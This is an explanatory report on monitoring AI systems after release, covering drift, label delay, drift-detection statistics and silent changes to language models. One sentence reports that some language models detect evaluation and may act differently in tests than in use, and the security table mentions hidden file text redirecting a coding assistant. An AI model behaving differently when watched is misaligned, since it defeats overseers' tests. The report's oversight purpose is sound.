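# Monitoring AI systems after deployment: drift, observability and systems that adjust themselves

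## Why AI systems are monitored after release

Monitoring an AI system means continuing to measure its inputs, its outputs and the effects of those outputs after release. Operators do this because a system that passed every test before release can still get worse afterwards. It may stay online and answer every request while a growing share of its answers are wrong. Software teams monitored their services long before modern AI, tracking how quickly a service responds, how often it fails and how much computing power it uses. These measurements still matter for an AI system, but they can all look normal while the quality of its output falls.

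### Models and the systems around them

In machine learning, a model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which can number from a few dozen to many billions, until its outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand.

Two systems serve as examples throughout, one of which is a card fraud detector. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) sets out the usual formulation. A payment becomes a vector x of n numbers that encode facts such as the amount and the terminal. Its label y is + for a fraud and − for a genuine payment, and the model gives each x a risk score. The operator picks a threshold, and the system acts on payments that score above it.

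The other is a coding assistant built on a large language model, which generates text piece by piece. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it reads some files, proposes an edit, runs the project's tests and tries again if they fail. The assistant is still a function from inputs to outputs, but its outputs are open-ended, since a dozen different patches might fix the same bug, whereas a payment is either fraudulent or not.

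In both cases the model is only one part of the product. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a typical fraud system as two detectors in sequence. The first runs while the customer waits and has about a hundred milliseconds, so it relies on simple expert rules and on models that look at little beyond the payment itself. Its operators tune it to avoid blocking honest customers, so it misses many frauds. The second runs after the payment has gone through. It compares the payment with the cardholder's past purchases and raises alerts, which human investigators check before they block a card. The coding assistant combines its model with standing instructions (the prompt) that its developer places ahead of each request, tools that let it open files and run commands, servers, and the editor where the programmer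 sees the result.

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, divide such a system into five layers:

- the preparation of input data
- inference, the step that turns a prepared input into an output
- an agentic layer, present only where a model plans several steps and uses tools
- the serving hardware and platform
- the application, with the people and the business that depend on it

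A fault can start in one layer and become visible in another, which makes it hard to explain by monitoring only the model. If a data feed starts to deliver amounts in cents when the fraud model expects euros, the model will keep computing scores as before, but from amounts that are 100 times too large. If a supplier replaces the language model behind the coding assistant, or a developer rewrites one sentence of the prompt, the assistant may behave differently even though the rest of the product is the same.

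### Training, release and the wait for the right answer

Developers normally hold some examples back from training and use them to test the finished model. For fraud detection, they usually train on earlier payments and test on later ones, so that the test resembles the real task of judging payments the model has not seen. If the results are good enough, the system enters deployment, the period in which it does real work. The operator may later retrain the model, which means training it again with newer examples and replacing the old version. Traditionally a person decides when to retrain, but some systems now update themselves from their own production data without anyone approving each change.

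Testing and retraining both need ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome used to judge an output. Before release, developers already have it because they test on past cases. After release, they have to wait for it, and this wait, called label delay, varies widely. A website operator knows within seconds whether a visitor clicked on a recommended link, while a bank that grants a one-year loan may need the whole year to find out whether the borrower repays.

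Card fraud lies somewhere in between. Nguyen and colleagues measured how long a real system took to block a card after its first fraud. Only about 1% of the defrauded cards were blocked within an hour, and 30% within a day. It took a week to ten days to block a large majority. Cardholders reported some of the remaining frauds themselves, sometimes weeks after the payment. In online shopping the usual label is the chargeback, in which the bank returns the money to the cardholder. It comes late, as *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains, because the cardholder first has to notice the fraud and then dispute it. So if the detector gets worse on a Monday, there may be no firm proof until the following week, after the losses have happened.

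Some labels never arrive. When the system declines a payment, the purchase does not take place and often nobody learns whether it was honest, so the detector's decisions remove some of the evidence needed to evaluate them. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies* describes one way to handle uneven labels, which is to blend two models. A "feedback" model trains on recent payments that investigators have checked, and a "delayed" model trains on older payments whose outcomes have come in. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much each contributes. The feedback data is recent but includes only payments that looked suspicious enough to check, while the delayed data is older but more representative.

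How long it takes to discover a mistake by the coding assistant depends on the kind of mistake. Compile errors show up in seconds and failing tests in minutes, but a security hole may go unnoticed for months. Good engineers can disagree about whether a patch was a sensible way to solve the problem, so that question may never be settled.

### Why testing before release is not enough

The fullest official account of the problem is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a report from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the US standards agency NIST. In it, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call tests before release valuable but limited, and their reasons apply to both running examples.

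Developers mostly run pre-release tests under controlled conditions. Real users phrase requests in ways the testers did not think of, combine the system with other software and use it for tasks it was not designed for. Some recent language models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in use.

An AI agent can also produce different results when given the same instruction twice, so one successful trial proves little, and even a long series of successful trials can miss serious errors. Suppose a coding assistant completes 300 test tasks without a serious error. If its true error rate were 1%, this would still happen about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At 100,000 requests a day, that rate would mean about a thousand serious errors daily. The rate in actual use could be higher still, because this calculation assumes that the test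 tasks resemble the real ones.

The third problem is that the world changes after the test data are collected. Fraudsters change their methods when the old ones stop working. Shoppers behave differently in December. New versions of programming libraries come out after a language model is trained, and code that was right last year stops working. Statisticians call a change over time in the mix of inputs and correct answers *drift*. More testing before release can reduce the first two problems, but it cannot do much about drift because the relevant data do not exist yet.

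### How mature the practice is

The NIST centre held three workshops in April and May 2025 to find out what practitioners do and where they struggle. One brought together 33 federal staff, another 26 invited specialists from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 attendees, including cloud providers, companies that deploy AI, outside evaluators and academics. About 200 participants came from outside government. The team also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and papers by theme.

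Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any measurement, possibly continuous, taken once a system is at least partly in operation. They include only measurements of the system and the components it directly interacts with, and leave out those of the wider economy or of how fast AI spreads. They distinguish six categories, and the last column of the table below applies each to one of the running examples.

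| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | What share of frauds does the detector catch this month? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Does the risk score arrive within a hundred milliseconds? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output of high quality? | How often do programmers rewrite the assistant's code? |
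| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Can text hidden in a file redirect the assistant? |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant laws and rules? | May the operator keep these payment records, and for how long? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do wrongly declined payments fall mainly on one group of customers? |

Human factors made up a larger share of what workshop attendees said than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that the gap in human factors could mean researchers have neglected how people interact with these systems. Both the workshops and the papers gave less attention to operational and compliance monitoring.

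Their main finding is that the field agrees on the need for monitoring but does not yet have validated methods, settled best practices or even common terms. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one attendee said. In the functionality category, which is closest to this report's subject, participants and papers reported missing ground truth, a lack of agreed baselines and difficulty detecting drift. Others cited cost, a shortage of qualified staff and the privacy of users whose conversations are logged.

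Monitoring is also difficult because no single party has all the relevant information. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information used to monitor the most advanced systems: data on how a model is integrated and used, usage data from particular applications, and records of impacts and incidents. For the coding assistant, the model's supplier would hold most of the first kind and the company that sells the assistant most of the second, while much of the third would come from customers whose software fails.

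The NIST report is good evidence of what specialists find hard, but it does not measure how often deployed systems degrade or which methods catch the degradation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) is a better source on what people have built and tried. It reviews 136 studies, of which 100 are academic publications and 36 are "grey" literature (tool documentation, company websites, blogs, theses and preprints). It leaves out large language models, so it is much more relevant to the fraud detector than to the coding assistant.

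These studies most often monitor model performance, drift in the input data and anomalies (rare, strange inputs). Privacy, trust and environmental sustainability appear only in a few academic papers, and only one of the 136 papers monitors business value or user engagement. This is odd, because a company runs a fraud detector to lose less money without annoying its customers, and hardly any of these papers measure whether it does.

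Academic and industry sources describe some of the same kinds of monitoring but emphasize different concerns. The grey literature cites declining model performance as a motive more often than academic papers do (28% against 13%), and also cites the shortage of labels more often (8% against 3%). Naveed and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference over labels to academic work often assuming that labels are available. Academic papers cite safety violations more often (17% against 8%), largely because many of them study physical machines such as autonomous vehicles. Academics tend to propose frameworks and test them in the laboratory, while industry sources tend to present finished tools, often with no evaluation. Only about 13% of all the studies were evaluations in an industrial setting.

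A second review by largely the same team, which also covered generative AI, gives little reason to think that the evidence has caught up. For this 2026 paper, Naveed and colleagues selected 94 sources on monitoring in production, 78 of which presented an approach or a tool. Of those 78, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine reported results from live production. No source covered all five layers of a system, and only eight covered four. The evidence is thinnest for products like the coding assistant. Of the 50 sources on generative AI, 46 were grey literature, and 33 were the websites of monitoring tools. Some of these sites cite thousands of customer teams or billions of monitored outputs, which shows that people use the tools but not that the tools catch failures.

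Operators can choose from many tools to check whether a deployed system still does its job, but there is little evidence about which ones work. The choice depends on three questions: whether the world, the system or the quality of its output has changed, whether the operator's records would show the change, and whether a person or the system itself decides how to respond.

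## What drift is, and what it is not

Formally, drift is a change over time in P(X,Y), the joint distribution of a system's inputs X and correct answers Y. For the fraud detector, P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of payment and label, such as an honest €40 grocery payment or a fraudulent €900 late-night phone purchase. If P(X,Y) in June differs from P(X,Y) in January, the data have drifted. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the same definition under the name "dataset shift". The definition doesn't involve the model, so data can drift without any model getting worse.

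### Three kinds of drift

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

In the first line, P(X) is how often each kind of payment occurs, and P(Y|X) is the chance that a payment of that kind is fraudulent. In the second, P(Y) is the overall share of frauds, and P(X|Y) describes what frauds and honest payments typically look like. The three standard kinds of drift correspond to changes in different factors:

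- *Covariate shift*: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. In December people make more late-night purchases, but any given late-night purchase is as risky as before.
- *Label shift*: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. Arrests halve the number of active fraudsters, and the rest carry on with the same methods.
- *Concept drift*: P(Y|X) changes. Fraudsters start testing stolen cards with small grocery payments, so a payment that was almost certainly honest last year is now suspicious.

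These kinds of drift overlap. By Bayes' theorem, P(fraud|x) = P(x|fraud) · P(fraud) / P(x), so when fraud becomes rarer, the chance that a particular payment is fraudulent usually falls too. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes this point about label shift in general. The term "concept drift" is more useful when it covers only changes in P(Y|X) that the new frequency of fraud does not explain. Otherwise nearly every label shift would also count as concept drift, even though the two need different remedies.

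*Shift Happens* describes a simple remedy for pure label shift, in which the operator corrects the model's scores with Bayes' theorem without changing the model. Suppose fraud falls from 2% to 0.5% of payments. The odds of fraud before looking at a payment then fall from about 0.0204 to 0.0050, or to roughly a quarter. The odds for each payment shrink by the same factor, so a score of 50% becomes about 20%. Concept drift has no such formula, because the relation between payments and fraud has changed in an unknown way.

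Covariate shift and label shift can also be hard to tell apart. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that the same change can satisfy both definitions unless one adds a further condition. According to *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022), it can be impossible to know in advance which has occurred, even though the two assumptions lead to noticeably different estimates. The paper recommends assuming label shift when the class causes the features. Fraud fits that description fairly well, since a thief making the payment causes it to look odd.

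Practitioners use the words more loosely. Naveed and colleagues, for example, apply "label drift" to shifts in the model's own predictions. Predicted fraud may rise because real fraud has risen or because the detector has a fault.

Drift also varies in timing. A data breach that puts thousands of card numbers on sale overnight causes sudden drift. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for describing dataset shift, gives an ageing population and slowly evolving medical guidelines as examples of gradual drift, and warns that performance may decline unnoticed until somebody reviews the model. Recurring drift returns on a schedule, as December shopping does. Comparing this week with last week will catch the sudden drift from a breach but can miss gradual drift, because each weekly change is so small. It will also raise an alarm every December, unless the operator compares with the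 previous December instead.

### Fewer frauds, same detector

Label shift can make a detector much less useful while its accuracy stays almost the same. For example, suppose a detector catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest payments. If fraud falls from 2% to 0.5% of payments, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent drops from about 27% to 8%, while accuracy stays at about 95%.

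| | Fraud at 2% | Fraud at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 2,000 | 500 |
| Frauds flagged | 1,800 | 450 |
| Honest payments flagged | 4,900 | 4,975 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 27% | 8% |
| Accuracy (share of all payments judged correctly) | 94.9% | 95.0% |

Investigators used to find fraud in about one of every four alerts, and now they find it in one of every twelve. This drop does not show up in accuracy because most payments are legitimate. A detector that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate before the change and 99.5% accurate after it.

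The 90% and 5% rates stay fixed because each describes how the detector treats one class of payment, and label shift doesn't change what payments in each class typically look like. These rates are useful for checking whether the detector still separates frauds from honest payments, but precision is a better measure of whether the investigators' time is well spent. The operator could restore some precision by raising the threshold, but the detector would then miss more fraud.

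The choice of metric matters just as much with real data. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* follows a model that was trained on 2016 survey data to estimate people's risk of severe tooth loss and then left unchanged. AUC, a common metric, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The model's AUC fell only from 0.864 in 2016 to 0.850 in 2024, so anyone tracking only that metric would have seen very little wrong. Over the same period, however, the ratio of actual to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79, so by 2024 the model predicted over a quarter more cases than there were.

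### Drift without degradation, and the reverse

Degradation is a fall in how well a system does its job. If f is the whole system, from raw input to final output, its expected error is the average of loss(f(X),Y) over P(X,Y). This average depends only on f and P(X,Y), so expected performance cannot fall unless one of them changes, though measured performance can still vary by chance.

Many changes in P(X,Y) do little harm. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examines a registry of intensive-care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020. After adjustment, 15 of 37 associations between patient factors and death differed significantly between eras. Yet a model built on earlier patients still ranked later patients well by risk of death, because the changes partly cancelled out. It did predict too many deaths overall in the last part of the period, but re-estimating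 the baseline risk can correct that kind of error without a new model.

Whether a system has degraded can also depend on who uses it. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* takes a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and runs it without retraining on data from 2018 to 2023. Its AUC was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 afterwards, so it ranked patients as well as before. But its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 makes the model look better than it was, because it comes from the training data. Even so, the degradation would have affected a bed manager more than a triage nurse.

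A system can degrade without drift when the system itself changes but the world does not. For example, a developer might rewrite the coding assistant's prompt, or a bug in the surrounding software might cut off long files before the model reads them. The patches then get worse, even though programmers send the same requests and the right answers have not changed.

Sometimes accuracy falls because the task has become harder. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that the usual metrics cannot distinguish this from a decline caused by an outdated model. If fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary shopping, fraudulent and legitimate payments look more alike, and even a freshly trained detector will make more mistakes. One way to check is to train a new model on recent data and compare it with the old one on the same payments. If both do equally badly, retraining will not help much.

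For these reasons, an alarm about changed inputs is a poor substitute for measuring quality. Practitioners often use one when labels are late, although *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes such alarms as weakly correlated with actual performance loss.

### Three hard cases

When the data feed in the earlier example switches from euros to cents, the payments stay the same, but a recorded 5,000 now means a €50 purchase. This changes both P(X) and the chance of fraud for a given recorded x. By the formal definition this is drift, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms* notes that a simple linear transformation of all the data can produce concept shift. Naveed and colleagues, however, class incorrect formats and missing values as data-quality problems, separate from drift. Their classification is more practical here because the right response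 is to divide the new values by 100. An operator who treated the change as ordinary drift might retrain the model on a mixture of euros and cents.

A new group of users can cause either covariate shift or concept drift, depending partly on what the operator records. Suppose a bank starts to issue cards to students. If a student's payment is as risky as any other payment with the same recorded facts, this is covariate shift. But suppose a certain kind of late-night purchase is fraudulent 4% of the time among existing customers and 1% of the time among students, and the bank does not record who is a student. Once students make half of these purchases, the fraud rate for them falls from 4% to 2.5%. This is concept drift, because the same recorded facts now carry a different risk, although neither group has changed. If the bank recorded student status, the same event would count as covariate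 shift.

In the third case, a supplier changes the language model but keeps its name. The requests and their right answers stay the same, so strictly this is not drift, although many papers call it "model drift" or "LLM drift". The label is misleading for the customer, who cannot fix the problem by collecting newer data.

The best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. For the revised paper, Chen and colleagues gave the models 500 prime and 500 composite numbers and told them to reason step by step about whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 skipped the reasoning and nearly always answered that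 the number was composite. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four.

They also gave the models 50 easy programming problems. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% of the March answers.

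Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to the first version of the paper in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Capability comes mostly from the long, expensive first stage of training, while companies regularly adjust behaviour afterwards with cheaper fine-tuning. The paper's primality test had used only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they added 500 composites, they found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one "composite". They concluded that all the model versions were equally bad at the task.

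As with the fraud detector, accuracy depends on the mix of primes and composites in the test. But the revised paper used an even mix and still found a large drop. The choice of composites probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, most of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, while Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a prime factor below 30. The March GPT-4 may well have identified easy composites correctly and guessed on hard ones.

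Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of this proves a loss of capability, and the programming results support them. They also accepted that a change in behaviour can break a product just as badly as a loss of capability. A coding assistant that ran GPT-4's replies directly would have failed far more often in June, even though the code inside them had improved. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

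### Newer tests of language models

The 2023 study compared versions that OpenAI openly offered as different, so it did not show that suppliers change models unannounced. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked directly for unannounced changes. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first piece of text in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or nearly one per endpoint per year. Thirty-four affected models with public weights, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, and the method cannot show whether the answers got better or worse.

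Some model names are meant to point to a changing model. Abraham and Bucknall found in *Silent Updates* (2026) that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine model developers they examined also offer versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently points to. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they reach is the one described in the published safety tests.

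Pinning a model's version doesn't prevent changes in the product around it. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports repeated tests of how far xAI's Grok 4 endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the web, its scores averaged 33 in October 2025 and ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, with no documented change of version. Through the API, the average was 24.8 both times, which suggests that the web product had changed rather than the model.

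A pinned version may still perform better at some times than at others. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, collecting 6,930 answers. They found no overall trend, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in average scores. Heavy server load at busy times might explain these rhythms, but they did not establish the cause, and a single problem is a narrow test. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in the same version over an overlapping period. The two findings are compatible because Chauvin and colleagues compared whole days with each other, which would have averaged out a daily rhythm.

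Tests on more recent models also show fluctuation without a clear decline. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, most of them daily, on about a hundred everyday tasks in the second half of August 2026. Scores moved enough to change the rankings, but no model's score steadily rose or fell. In a July trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped slightly two days before OpenAI announced that it had altered the model. This is weak evidence of a link, because a few answers can move such a score by several points.

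### How common degradation is

For ordinary predictive models, the broadest experiment here is in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four types of model (a linear model, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) on each of 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. In each of thousands of simulated deployments, they picked a random date, trained a model on the preceding year's data and tested it some time later without retraining. They then divided its later error by its error at the time of training. Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

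Some of the models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. In a third group, the typical error stayed low but the gap between good and bad results widened, so an average would have hidden the problem. Other models' errors rose and fell with the seasons. A few models stayed accurate for years even though their data drifted.

Vela and colleagues argue that this ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift alone cannot explain. On one dataset, a neural network performed well for a year and then broke down, while a linear model stayed accurate, which shows that the choice of model matters a great deal. But a fixed model's expected error cannot rise unless the joint distribution changes, so some drift must have been present, even where the plotted data looked stable.

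The 91% figure also needs careful interpretation. All the tasks involved predicting a number, and 26 of the 32 datasets covered airports or shares, which hardly count as independent cases. The team kept only combinations that predicted well at first and left out data with abrupt changes. The figure does not measure how much worse each model became.

Newer work suggests that a model's accuracy at release poorly predicts how well it will last. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained many kinds of neural network on school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts up to a given date, then tested them on earlier and later periods. The models that were most accurate in their own period tended to degrade fastest, because they relied on specific details that later changed. Models built on frozen, general-purpose networks started out less accurate but declined more slowly.

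A model that is never retrained may also lose only a little accuracy. In the hospital admission simulation, retraining every six months raised average accuracy from 83.0% to 85.9%, and retraining every three months brought no further gain. None of these studies sampled products in use, so the share of deployed systems that are getting worse remains unknown.

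## Tests that detect a change in the data

Most drift monitoring comes down to comparing two batches of data and judging whether both could have come from the same source. For the fraud detector, the operator would:

1. choose a reference window, such as the payments used for training or a month when the detector worked well
2. choose a recent window, such as yesterday's payments
3. decide what to compare: one feature at a time (amount, hour, terminal), the model's risk scores, or all the features together
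4. compute a number that grows as the two windows become less alike
5. raise an alarm if that number passes a threshold

None of these steps requires labels, so the operator has a result the next morning instead of a week or more later. However, comparing inputs only reveals changes in P(X), so it misses concept drift that leaves P(X) unchanged.

The recent window can also be too short or too long. A one-day window contains a lot of random noise, while a 30-day window dilutes yesterday's change with 29 days of older data.

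### The population stability index

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current borrowers resemble those whose data was used to build a credit model. The operator sorts the values of a feature into bins. For each bin, e is the share of reference records that fall into it and a is the share of recent records. The index is the sum of (a − e)·ln(a/e) over all bins.

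Suppose the operator divides the reference payments into four equal groups by amount, and recent payments turn out to be smaller:

| Amount | Reference share (e) | Recent share (a) | (a − e)·ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Low | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| High | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

No term can be negative, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign. The highest bin contributes more than half of the total because it changed most in proportion.

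By the customary rule, an index value below 0.1 needs no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher may mean rebuilding the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both the index and these thresholds to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis, who did not tie them to a sample size or to any particular amount of damage. Other practitioners use a single threshold of 0.2, which *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) calls the standard industry setting. Our value of 0.23 would trigger an alarm under that rule, but under Lewis's it would call for investigation and not a rebuild. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that users apply the thresholds without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

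Those rates depend heavily on the number of records. If nothing has changed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of recent records and B is the number of bins. The index therefore averages about (B − 1)/n, or about 0.18 for 50 records in ten bins. In the four-bin example, chance would push the index above 7.8/n about 5% of the time. That cutoff is 0.26 for 30 payments and 0.008 for 1,000, so chance could easily produce an index of 0.23 with 30 payments but hardly with 1,000.

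Potgieter and colleagues simulated the consequences for the 0.25 threshold, above which the rule is to rebuild the model. With ten bins, 50 records and no change in the data, the index exceeded the threshold 24% of the time. They then introduced a moderate change, for which the index would be 0.1 if measured perfectly. The index exceeded the threshold in 55% of samples of 50 records but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. They count the second result as a failure to detect the change, which seems a little unfair, since an accurate measurement of 0.1 should fall below 0.25. But it is still a problem for a bank if the same rule leads to different decisions depending on the size of the portfolio.

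A larger change can also score above or below the threshold, depending on the sample. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), one altered variable had an average index above 0.25, but the index was below 0.25 in 27.5% of the simulated samples.

The index also misses any movement inside a bin. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) notes that it becomes infinite when a category appears in only one of the two windows. Potgieter and colleagues' version of the formula keeps the total finite by leaving out bins with no recent records, but a category that disappears completely then adds nothing directly to the index.

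### Comparing windows without bins

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the two windows without using bins. For every possible amount, it calculates the share of payments at or below that amount in each window. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In the example above, the cumulative shares at the three bin edges are 25%, 50% and 75% in the reference window and 40%, 70% and 90% in the recent one. The largest of these gaps is 20 percentage points. With 1,000 payments in each window, chance alone would produce a gap above roughly 6 points only 5% of the time, so a 20-point gap would be a clear alarm.

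The test needs values with a natural order, so it works for amounts but not for the channel through which a customer applied for credit (branch, website, phone). For channels, a chi-squared test on the category counts makes more sense. Even for amounts, the test is weak at detecting changes in rare extremes. If very large payments rise from 0.1% to 0.5% of the total, the gap is only 0.4 percentage points, although the bank may worry about those payments most.

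Both the KS test and the PSI normally compare one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half of all payments are large and half take place at night, with no connection between the two. If all the large payments later take place at night and all the small ones by day, each feature on its own still has the same distribution.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can catch this because it compares whole records. It starts from a similarity score for any two payments, usually exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between their feature vectors and σ controls how fast similarity fades with distance. Identical payments score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. Then:

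MMD² = average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the recent window − 2 × average similarity across the two windows

If nothing has changed, payments resemble those in the other window about as much as those in their own, and the statistic is close to zero. To set a threshold for detection, the operator pools all the payments, splits them at random into two new groups and recomputes the statistic, typically a hundred times or more. A change is detected if the original statistic is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. Most of the computation goes into comparing pairs of payments, and with 10,000 payments in each window there are about 200 million pairs.

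A third approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. The operator marks each reference payment "old" and each recent one "new", trains the classifier on half of them and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed and the groups are equal in size, the classifier can only guess. On 1,000 held-out payments it would get more than 526 right only about 5% of the time. Investigators can start with the payments most confidently classified as new. But the method needs enough data to train on, and a simple linear classifier would miss the night-time example above. The operator also has to remove fields such as dates and transaction numbers, which distinguish old payments from new even when there is no meaningful drift.

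Testing all features together can hide a change in one of them. Singh took census records with 14 features and gradually raised the ages by up to 20 years. For the larger shifts, the KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift and the classifier on up to 46%, while MMD with its default settings detected almost nothing. The other 13 features probably masked the change in age. There is therefore a good case for running both joint and single-feature tests, despite the extra alarms.

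### Text and images

These tests work badly on raw text and images. You can learn little about a photograph from a single pixel, and a programmer's request to the coding assistant is not a row of numbers. The usual solution is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or image so that similar items get similar lists. The operator can embed last month's requests and this week's, then compare the two sets with MMD or a classifier.

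Comparing the embeddings of a coding assistant's recent requests with those of earlier ones would probably show that many users had switched to another programming language, but not whether the assistant's patches had got worse. The result also depends on the embedding network. Two requests that need different answers may get nearly identical embeddings, and if the supplier updates the network, every request will suddenly appear to have changed.

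The other option is to test the deployed model's own outputs. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) published an early systematic comparison of the two approaches in *Failing Loudly*, using small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They simulated drift by adding noise; rotating, moving and zooming the images; removing images of one class; and making adversarial edits (tiny changes designed to fool a classifier). They also combined some of these shifts, and varied the strength of the changes and the share of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%).

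They tried reducing each image to fewer numbers with principal components, random projections, autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it) and the outputs of an ordinary image classifier. They then ran either separate KS tests on the resulting numbers or one joint MMD test. They also trained a classifier to tell old images from new ones.

The best method overall was to run a separate KS test on the probability a classifier assigns to each class, which is convenient for anyone who already runs a classifier.

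| Method | Shifts detected with 100 images | With 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| KS tests on class probabilities | 47% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 72% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 67% |
| Chi-squared test on predicted classes | 22% | 57% |

Even the best-performing method needed many images to detect subtle changes. It detected the removal of images from one class in 7% of trials with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. It detected the weakest noise in only 10% of trials with 10,000 images, though a change that barely affects the model's outputs may not matter much.

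Some of the changes the tests detected were harmless. When Rabanser and colleagues compared photographs of objects taken from one side with photographs taken from the other, the tests correctly found a difference, but the classifier worked just as well on both. The tests also found drift between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, which were supposed to be split at random, but the sixes slanted slightly differently in each. These experiments used small images and no live product, so they do not show how common harmless detections would be with text.

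Newer work on text has tried to reduce the computation needed to compare every pair of points. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) count how many nearest neighbours of reference points are themselves reference points. The count rises when the new data have moved away from the reference data, because the two sets of points mix less. A formula gives the count's expected value and spread when nothing has changed, so the operator does not need to reshuffle the data. The calculation ran faster than MMD and handled larger samples before running out of memory. Zakharov and colleagues designed it to spot machine-written text and unsupported answers, and did not test it on months of user requests. They also point out that neighbouring pieces of a text depend on each other, which violates the independence that standard tests assume. Successive requests from the same programmer would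 raise a similar problem.

### Detectors that watch the error rate

Stream detectors track the model's mistakes. *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas et al., 2004) introduced the drift detection method (DDM), which treats each prediction as a trial that is either right or wrong. After i predictions, the error rate is p and its standard error is s = √(p(1 − p)/i). DDM stores the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3·s_min. It then trains a new model on the examples that arrived after the warning.

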